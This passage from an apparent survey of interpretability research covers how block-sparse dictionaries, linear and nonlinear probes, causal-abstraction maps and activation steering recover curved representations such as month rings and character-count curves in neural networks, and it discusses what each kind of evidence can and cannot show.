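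Blocks also shorten descriptions. Specifying which 4 of 256 blocks are active takes about 27 bits, compared with about 86 for which 12 of 768 separate directions are active. Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries for DINOv3, a recent image model, by counting bits this way and including those needed for the coefficients and the remaining error. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

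A short description doesn't prove that the blocks match the network's own concepts, and other common scores aren't much better evidence. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting points. The most informative tests therefore use artificial data, where researchers know the correct answer.

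On one such test, Fel and colleagues matched each true shape with one block and measured how much of the shape's variance that block explained. Their three versions had average R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, because a single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle whose points are evenly spread. They also tested the method from *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which divides activation space into local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. It scored 0.38 because it assigns each activation to one region, whereas the test data were sums of several shapes. Changing it to add up contributions from several regions raised the score to 0.88.

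*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made the comparison fairer by letting the ordinary autoencoder regroup its directions after training. Its artificial data had 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, with four present at a time. In one version the features appeared independently, and in the other some tended to appear together, as concepts do in real text.

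| Method | R², independent features | R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Directions regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Directions regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping closes much of the gap when features are independent. It does worse when they are correlated, because the grouping methods can merge two concepts that often appear together.

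In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, the blocks still split some shapes under nearly ideal conditions, with the right number of active blocks and enough dimensions in each. A split shape almost always ended up in exactly two blocks, which held nearly perpendicular parts of it. Using more or fewer blocks didn't help. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits seem to depend on how training begins. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already accepted. This makes the two halves of a split shape compete, and it raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the correlated data.

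### Blocks in trained networks

The best example from a real network comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues trained a block dictionary on it and found one block that was active for every orientation. Because they drew the test curves themselves, they knew each curve's angle and could check that the block traced a closed loop as the angle made a full turn. The loop combined waves that repeated once, twice and three times per turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The rings that represent months in language models similarly include faster waves.

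On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues had no known shapes to check against. They used the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, to measure how many dimensions each block used. It averaged about three, even when blocks could use up to 16. The stable rank can be well below the number of dimensions a shape spans. If each wave in the InceptionV1 loop splits its variance evenly between two dimensions, the loop has a stable rank of about 3.4 but spans at least six dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and another image model and found that most features were spread over several blocks.

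Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of grouped directions on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside a single group. An ordinary autoencoder spread the months much more thinly. Among 77 of its directions that responded to month names, the top 12 made up only 28% of the activity. Among eight groups that responded to month names, the top two made up 67%. In GPT-2, they chose the group that best detected a family of words, such as weekdays or colours, and used its six coefficients to predict which member of the family the text mentioned. They were right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary autoencoder using up to six directions. They used labels only after training, to choose and score the groups.

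The groups had drawbacks. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with ones rebuilt from the groups, the model kept 98.7% of its predictive performance, compared with 99.6% or more for ordinary autoencoders. Short written explanations were also slightly worse at predicting the activity of groups than of single directions. A group doesn't always correspond to one concept, either. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so a researcher would still have to decide whether the group holds one shape or four.

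Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, conclude that grouping alone doesn't ensure that a concept ends up in one group, so they use some labels, in the form of object outlines in photographs, to set up the groups and guide their training. They withheld the outlines for some object types. For those types, the best single group detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for a block dictionary trained with the same labels but without their group setup and training adjustments.

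## Nonlinear probes and what they can prove

Most of the methods so far apply linear functions to the activation, even when the shape they recover is curved. A small neural network used as a probe can compute nonlinear functions, so it could read a position from a plane, a sphere or a crumpled sheet without anyone choosing the shape first. But it might also compute positions that the model itself never computed.

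A probe with unlimited capacity and training data could act as an atlas, matching the name "Lake of the Ozarks" to the lake's coordinates. It would get a perfect score on any layer that still distinguished one name from another, even if the model had learned no geography. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this as a reason for using linear probes. In that study, nonlinear probes were more accurate but didn't change the conclusions.

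### Reading the gap

Researchers often fit both kinds of probe and compare the scores. The usual interpretation, as in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a large gap indicates a nonlinear representation. But a gap can have at least three causes:

- The researcher chose the wrong target. In Othello-GPT, the colour of a disc is a nonlinear function of two things that the network stores linearly.
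- The representation really is curved. On a circle, a linear probe for the angle can't get an R² above 0.61, while a nonlinear probe can come close to 1.
- The probe does the computation itself, using ingredients that the network holds but hasn't combined.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports a likely case of the third. It probed the text half of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, for the spatial relations described in captions. In the early layers, a nonlinear probe found more spatial information than a linear one, scoring up to 0.214 on the study's measure, but this advantage had disappeared by layer 10. The same kind of probe scored 0.218 when given just a list of each caption's words, without CLIP, so the probe probably derived the extra information from the words itself.

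A more flexible probe does not always score higher. On the word lists, the linear probe scored 0.359, well above the nonlinear one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the two kinds of probe by selectivity, which is the score on the real labels minus the score on random labels. For word identity and grammatical endings, nonlinear probes mostly had about the same selectivity as linear ones or lower, although they did better in Turkish for several families of models. Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes gained at most 0.02 in R² over linear ones on places and dates.

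### A city learned from distances

Xia, Chen and colleagues report a much larger gap in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025). They invented a city 100 km across, with 1,024 places at random positions, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences giving the distance and bearing from one place to another. The model never received coordinates. They later trained it on descriptions of shortest routes. Their nonlinear probes had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The table gives average errors on held-out places.

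| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a named place | 4.99 km | 1.18 km |
| Current position along a route | 18.68 km | 3.01 km |
| Distance between two named places | 17.89 km | 0.85 km |

On the original model, before the extra training, the nonlinear probe's average error for named places was 39.19 km. Guessing the centre of the city every time would give about 38.3 km, so the probe was not producing the city's layout on its own.

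The target alone could explain the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes in the third row. The distance between two places is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), which isn't a linear function of their coordinates. Reflecting the whole city from east to west changes every x but no distance, so for evenly spread places neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with distance. The same is true of y₁ and y₂, by a north-south reflection. A linear probe on a perfect flat map would therefore have an R² of zero. The actual linear probe had an R² of 0.20, so it must have used something besides plain coordinates. The nonlinear probe had an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places, but it could have achieved this by reading the four coordinates and applying Pythagoras's theorem.

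The gap in the first row may come from overfitting. Xia and colleagues used ordinary least squares with no ridge penalty, and the model's activations have 896 entries. If they split the places as in their main experiment, they fitted 896 weights per coordinate to about 921 places. For normally distributed activations, a standard formula puts the expected squared error of such a fit at

(922 × 919) / (921 × 23) ≈ 40

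times that of the best possible linear probe, which makes the typical error about six times larger. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide. But the linear error was only about four times the nonlinear one, and a ridge penalty might close the gap completely.

Overfitting is less likely to explain the second row, because those probes were trained on 20,000 routes. It is unclear which model the row describes, since the text and the figures indicate different route-trained models. For the other model, the nonlinear error was 4.72 km, still a quarter of the linear error.

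Here a nonlinear probe may be doing the last step of the position calculation itself. After "go east for 4 km", the change in x is the distance travelled multiplied by +1 for east, −1 for west and 0 for north or south. If the activation holds direction and distance separately, a nonlinear probe can multiply them, which a linear probe can't do. Alternatively, the model might have calculated the position and stored it on a curved sheet. Fitting a separate linear probe for each direction of travel would help distinguish these explanations. In Othello, fitting separate linear probes for black's and white's turns would serve the same purpose.

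Some of the evidence for a map in this model doesn't depend on a probe. Xia and colleagues found that distances between the activations of places correlated strongly with distances in the city. They also trained a version of the model only on questions and answers, which predicted distances more accurately than the main model (an average error of 0.003% compared with 0.11%). Yet the locations that the nonlinear probe read from this version's activations were off by 23.10 km on average. A poor nonlinear probe score on one activation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about where things are.

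### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer case of nonlinear storage in the magnitude codes of small recurrent networks. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, a single running vector has to hold the whole sequence.

Here is how such a code could store two tokens. Let token a be the vector (1, 0) and token b the vector (0, 1). Store the first token at full size, add the second at a tenth of its size, and there are four possible results:

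| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

To decode (1, 0.1), we start with the larger entry, which is the first, so the first token is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), so the second token is b.

A linear probe can read the first token by checking which entry is larger, but it can't read the second. All four vectors lie on one line, since each vector's entries add to 1.1. Moving along the line from (0, 1.1) to (1.1, 0), the second token goes b, a, b, a, so no single threshold separates the a's from the b's. With the two tokens coded as +1 and −1, the best linear prediction of the second has an R² of 0.01.

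Someone who knows the scale can change the second token by adding 0.1 × (1, −1) to (1, 0.1), which gives (1.1, 0) and turns "a, b" into "a, a". Changing the first token means adding a vector along the same direction but ten times as long, so no subspace holds only one of the tokens.

Csordás and colleagues tested for codes like this by editing the vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. For the linear edits, they learned a rotation of the vector, assigned some of the rotated axes to each position in the sequence, and replaced the values on those axes with values from another sequence. They also tried assigning axes to pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the magnitude edits, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old one's. The table shows how often each edit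 worked.

| Size of the running vector | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks have little room for separate directions. Giving every symbol its own direction at every position would take 270 directions, while a magnitude code needs only 30. The network scales each new token with a gate that controls how much of it enters the vector, and in the small networks this gate closes gradually over the sequence.

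The last row also shows why a successful nonlinear edit doesn't identify the code a network uses. At size 1,024, each position has its own linear subspace, yet the magnitude edit still works 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's adjustable scales can imitate how the larger networks' gates close.

Nonlinear probes can miss a magnitude code. At size 64, a probe with a hidden layer failed when it had to output the whole sequence at once, but probes that decoded one token, removed it and moved on to the next succeeded. The two-token example suggests why. With nine tokens and two symbols there are 512 sequences, and along the line the last token switches between a and b 511 times. A probe with one hidden layer would need about 500 bends to follow it. Someone who tried only a linear probe and an ordinary nonlinear one would have found two low scores and might have concluded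 that the sequence wasn't encoded.

### Are there magnitude codes in transformers?

Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, though they suspect such codes could arise there too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists this kind of code only for GRUs. Its nonlinear examples for transformers are mostly circles and spirals.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) rescaled every language-model activation to length one and found that linear probes did almost as well as before, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. This shows that the concepts it tested don't depend on the overall length of the activation, but it doesn't rule out magnitude codes that use different scales within a vector. A code like the one in the two-token example would produce similar results, because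 its four vectors still point in four different directions after rescaling, and their lengths show only whether the two tokens match.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that vector length in Pythia models seemed to carry some information about how deeply a word is nested in the grammar of a sentence. The paper calls this a working hypothesis and says it may not hold for models that normalise their activations differently. Carrying this information is also very different from storing a sequence of tokens at different scales.

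### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that editing an activation and watching the output doesn't avoid the trouble with flexible probes if the researcher can use any nonlinear map to choose the edit. This holds even though the model has to respond to the edit.

Their proof concerns causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network outputs whether two cities are in the same hemisphere, north or south. The proposed algorithm finds each city's latitude and compares the signs. To test it, a researcher looks for an alignment map, a one-to-one function that turns the activation into a new list of numbers, one of which represents the first city's latitude. The researcher replaces that number with its value from another input, converts the list back into an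 activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the output always matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
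- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Countably many inputs, even with swaps at earlier layers, produce only countably many activations, while a single real number can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give each activation its own code and store that code in every number on the new list. Any one of these numbers is then enough to recover the input and any earlier swaps, and so whatever the algorithm would have computed, including the latitude.

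Swapping one number creates a list with mismatched codes, which no ordinary input would produce. The map can be defined to convert this list back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them because the mismatched lists are also countable.

The finished map is a large lookup table that itself supplies the response to each swap, so it would find latitudes even in a network that had memorised the answer for every pair of cities.

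The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. Their first task was to decide whether the vectors match within both of two pairs or within neither. The answer is yes or no, so accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing. With nonlinear maps, they reached more than 80% accuracy under intervention on small networks with random weights. When they used rotations on a trained network, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate. But nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer.

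They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, which makes the result more worrying in practice. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's during training.

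Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in a curved form, but if any map is allowed, a successful test means nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow between these extremes.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to limit the form of the map. If every permitted map preserves a property, then that property of the recovered shape also belongs to the activations. Any other property of the shape may come from the map.

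| Maps allowed | What they leave unchanged |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and a change of scale | Angles and relative distances |
| Invertible linear maps | Flatness and the number of dimensions the shape spans |
| Continuous maps with a continuous inverse | Intrinsic dimension, and whether the shape is a line, a loop or a sphere |
| Any one-to-one map | Only which activations differ from each other |

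A continuous map can stretch a timeline or bend it into an arch, but it can't join the two ends. If a researcher allows such maps, finding a loop is meaningful but its proportions are not. The map in the proof falls in the last row, where even a line and a sphere can't be told apart. A continuous map with enough parameters can still fit any finite set of distinct activations, so continuity isn't enough by itself.

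Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose its activation also records the subject's gender, which the model doesn't use for the verb. Write gender as −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and number as −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The activation is then (−3, −1) for one man and (3, −1) for one woman. If a researcher replaces the man's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's, his activation becomes (0, 2) and the verb changes to "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, but only because the chosen direction mixes gender with number. The team found features like this in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concluded that a high success rate under intervention is necessary but not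 sufficient.

### Unseen regions and untrained networks

The next reply is to test the probe on new cases, because a lookup table fails on entries it has never seen. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed on the new names. The equivalent test for coordinates is to hold out a whole region. Xia and colleagues held out places at random, so a flexible probe could have interpolated between neighbouring places.

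Passing a regional test is good evidence for the map, but failing it is harder to interpret. Nothing forces a neural network probe fitted to half a circle to continue the curve correctly through the other half, even if the model's circle is perfect. A probe for the sine and cosine has only two sets of weights, so with little noise it could learn them from half the circle and still read the rest. Restricting the form of the map therefore makes the regional test fair.

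Researchers should also compare the model with an untrained network, even when the probe is linear. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) turned two coordinates into 256 random waves and passed these through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates with an R² close to 1. A small gap between linear and nonlinear probes therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a flat map.

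Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network. For networks trained to output the coordinates, it was 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalised large weights. The reverse R² separates a flat map from a random layout, but they acknowledge that it underrates curved maps. A perfect circle would score only 0.30 when predicted linearly from its angle. A nonlinear reverse regression would raise the circle's score to 1, but it would do the same for the random network, whose activations also depend only on the coordinates.

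Several restrictions together can make a recovered shape convincing, though no single one is enough. A linear probe for the three Cartesian coordinates might be fitted without cities in the Americas and still put those cities in the right places. If the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the network, the probe is unlikely to have produced the globe shape itself. A nonlinear probe that scored higher on randomly chosen cities would be much weaker evidence.

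## Testing whether the model uses the geometry

A probe may read a coordinate that the model doesn't use, because each later layer reads the residual stream through its own weights, and a direction that those weights don't pick up has no effect on the output. Researchers test whether a model uses a coordinate by steering it, which means changing the activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

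### The direction that reads and the direction that changes

Moving an activation along a probe's weights changes the coordinate the probe reads, but it often changes other things too. Suppose an activation has two entries, (z + n, n), where z is latitude and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. The probe (1, −1) reads latitude perfectly, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels n. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises latitude by two and lowers formality by one. To raise latitude by one without changing formality, we have to add (1, 0).

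Here the network stores latitude along the direction (1, 0). The Manifold Probe estimates such storage directions separately from its readouts, so researchers can use the storage directions for steering.

### Editing flat coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2-7b for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as one of their probes. The activity of one "time neuron" in layer 19 correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model three prompts, about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a series of fixed values on every token. This changed the predicted decade for all three. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as a control. Three prompts are enough to show that the neuron can affect dates, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

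They also held neurons at zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where zeroing each neuron hurt the predictions most. For one "space neuron", all ten were about climate, and in the worst case the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about eight. For another, the correct token was "Europe" in five of the ten. For the time neuron, only two of the ten were digits of a year and most of the others were parts of song or album titles, so the neuron probably does more than store dates.

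Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the coordinates that a probe reads from a model, instead of one neuron. They fitted coordinate probes to two language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, and trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer. They then used gradient descent to adjust a city's activation in an earlier layer until the probe's prediction moved closer to the true location. In GPT-Neo, this made the classifier more accurate, while moving the activation the opposite way made it less accurate and adding random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer.

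The random control shows that the direction of the edit matters, but a network with no map could give the same result. In the network that encodes only whether a place is in France, Kenya or Japan, a longitude probe with an intercept of 59 can give the three countries weights of −57, −21 and 79. Pushing an activation west along these weights strengthens France, strengthens Kenya a little and weakens Japan, much as the edit to Tokyo did. The result also depends on a classifier that Chen and colleagues trained, whose answers needn't match the model's.

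They therefore tested GPT-Neo's own predictions, using prompts that ended "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, so better spatial information couldn't help much.

The large fall may have happened only because the edits damaged the model's predictions in general. With a squared-error probe, steps towards the true location shrink as the probe's error shrinks, but steps away from it grow as the error grows. Eighty steps away could push the activation far outside the range the model normally produces. A random edit of the same total length would have tested this, but the study doesn't report one for these predictions.

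*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* reports larger effects in the intended direction. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". They found a direction in the activations for each of six spatial relations, added one of them at the last token before the model answered, and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". Overall, 74% of the answers matched. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this can't explain why "behind", a single word, did so much worse.

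The main results include no random direction for comparison. More seriously, an edit just before the answer may make the word "above" more likely without changing where the model represents the object. A stricter test would change the object's represented position and then ask a different question, such as which of the two objects would get wet first in the rain. The Othello interventions come closer to this test, because editing the representation of a disc changed which moves the network predicted elsewhere on the board.

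### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced a curved representation from the layers that build it to the output it affects. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings.

Tokens don't come with character counts, so to predict a line break the model has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. In the main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight remain, so the model should break the line. A shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted. On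 ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly by the third line at every width.

A linear probe predicted the character count from activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. However, when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The curve looks like a coil in its three leading dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is one, but it spans a subspace of about six dimensions, which capture 95% of its variance.

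The curve also ripples. Activations for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. Ideally, each count's activation would resemble only those of its close neighbours, but that would take many more dimensions. Reducing the pattern to six dimensions keeps only its slower waves, which can't add up to a narrow peak of similarity without overshooting on either side.

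A straight line would need fewer dimensions, but 150 evenly spaced counts along it would require some very long vectors. Transformers rescale activations between steps, which would squeeze the long vectors together and make high counts hard to tell apart.

### How attention heads compare two curves

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, scores how much the current token should draw on an earlier one. It computes the score by applying one linear map to the current token's activation and another to the earlier token's, then taking the dot product. Here the earlier token is the last line break, where the model stores the line width on a second curve.

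To see how this works, simplify both curves to circles. Put count i at angle iω and width k at angle kω, where ω is a small fixed angle. If the head's maps turn the count forward by an extra εω, the score is

cos((k − i − ε)ω)

which is highest when i = k − ε. The head therefore responds most strongly when ε characters remain, whatever the line width is. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines through the origin, the score would be proportional to i × k. For a given width it would just keep growing with the count, with no peak near the end of the line.

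Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this. Before one head's maps, the directions for count and width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the maps, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The model uses several of these heads with different offsets because the output of one alone can be ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The sum of the heads' outputs is a curve that spaces the possible values evenly.

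After using curves to make the comparison, the model represents the space remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature near the end of the network. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, and the model uses this nearly flat layout to decide whether to break the line. On real text, the boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

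### Interfering with the count

The researchers first removed the count subspace from one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for another count c, the edit is

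x → x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers applied the edit to the last two tokens in three early layers, adjusting the count for the earlier token to match. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

A third test checked whether drawing the counting heads' attention away from the last line break would disrupt the model's prediction, as the mechanism implies. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. The researchers inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line. The heads' attention shifted partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only moderate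 effects, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The first two tests show that the model uses the subspace, but they would give the same result whatever shape the counts formed inside it. The evidence that the curvature matters comes from the weights of the attention heads, which rotate one curve to line up with the other. The "@@" result is particularly convincing because it confirmed a predicted failure that nobody had used to develop the explanation. The explanation still has gaps, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

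Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the behaviour with only probes and edits, and made little progress. They hadn't separated the count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the features of a sparse dictionary.

Other models may have a curve but make little use of it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers. They found curved geometry, but the model largely used linear representations to compare the numbers, even when there were three. The task may explain why this model differs. Which of two numbers is larger depends only on the sign of their difference, and a linear function can compute that difference, so there is less need for a curve.

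### Through the circle or around it

If a model uses a curve, steering in a straight line can give strange results. If January is at (1, 0) and July is at (−1, 0) on a circle of months, the midpoint between them is the centre, (0, 0), which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. Along the straight path, the nearest month is January until the centre and July after it, so steering skips April and the other months in between.

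The problem is milder on a path between months that aren't quite opposite. January and June are 150° apart, and the midpoint between them is 26% of the radius from the centre. The angle changes by 13° over the first quarter of the path and by 124° over the middle half.

The effect of a fixed steering vector also depends on the starting point. The step from January to July is (−2, 0). Adding it to April, at (0, 1), gives (−2, 1), which points almost exactly towards June instead of October and is more than twice as far from the centre as any real month. No single added vector can move every month forward by six. That takes a half-turn, which is a linear map like the rotations in Haiku's attention heads.

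Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer they averaged the activations at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. The outputs can form a curve because a model that answers "Friday" also gives a little probability to Thursday and Saturday. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q, they used

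d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

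The researchers then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one answer to another, and averaged the results over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single answer.

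Part of this contrast arises because they built the curve to pass through the average activation for Tuesday, where it isn't surprising that the model outputs "Tuesday". Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the activation there may already hold little more than the answer. This could explain some of the match between the two curves.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the output along its own natural curve. The resulting path followed the bends of the activation curve. This result is harder to attribute to how they fitted the activation curve.

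### A side effect of steering straight

*The Shape of Beliefs* measured the side effects of editing activations along a straight line. Llama-3.2-1B had read numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the researchers wanted it to predict numbers with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. They moved its last-layer activation in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. It stayed much closer to 100 when they moved the activation along the curve through the average activations for intermediate means.

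Pushing along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700 also widened the spread. Changing the direction gradually to follow the probes for the means in between kept the spread steady from about 300 to 500, but not over the whole range.

The straight path leaves the curve for a spread of 100, which the study describes as leaving the manifold, but the wide predictions along it may still be ones the model can make without steering. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's unsteered predictions widened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. The experiment therefore shows that straight steering changes both the mean and the spread, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change only one. It doesn't establish that steering puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

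### Moving release years

Modell used the time curve in Llama-2-7b to change the years the model gave for 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade. For a target year z, the edit added 100 times the curve's vector for z to the activation at the last token of the title. Modell tried 70 target years at each of 32 layers and compared how probable an answer within two years of the target was with and without the edit.

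The edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. Their success also depended heavily on the target year. The model still gave a valid year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

With a factor of 100, the edited activation doesn't land on the curve. The experiment uses the curve to get a direction for each year. A straight timeline would give only two directions, earlier and later, which would make it hard to target a particular year in between. The success of the edits is therefore a hint that the bends matter. But the experiment compared the edits only with the unedited model, and a comparison with a straight timeline would have been more informative.

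The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20, although the probes could still read release dates about as well in the later layers. Presumably the model had already copied the date from the title to later tokens by then, and no longer used the date stored at the title for its answer.

### Directions that leave the manifold

At any point on a manifold, the tangent directions run along it and the normal directions are perpendicular to it. On the unit circle, the tangent direction at (1, 0) is (0, 1), and the normal direction is (1, 0), which points away from the centre.

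*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions to distinguish round representations from straight ones. The vector from the origin to a point on the circle is perpendicular to the tangent direction at that point, so its projection onto that direction is zero. The same holds for a sphere. If a network stores a concept along a ray from the origin, the vector points in the tangent direction, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

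One test of this used a small network with two tasks. The network used two circles to add numbers modulo 53, and it reproduced a list of eight values that it stored along rays. When only the tangent part of each activation was kept, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved the addition but badly damaged the network's reproduction of the list. The causal result is clean, but the conditions were easy because the circles were nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart.

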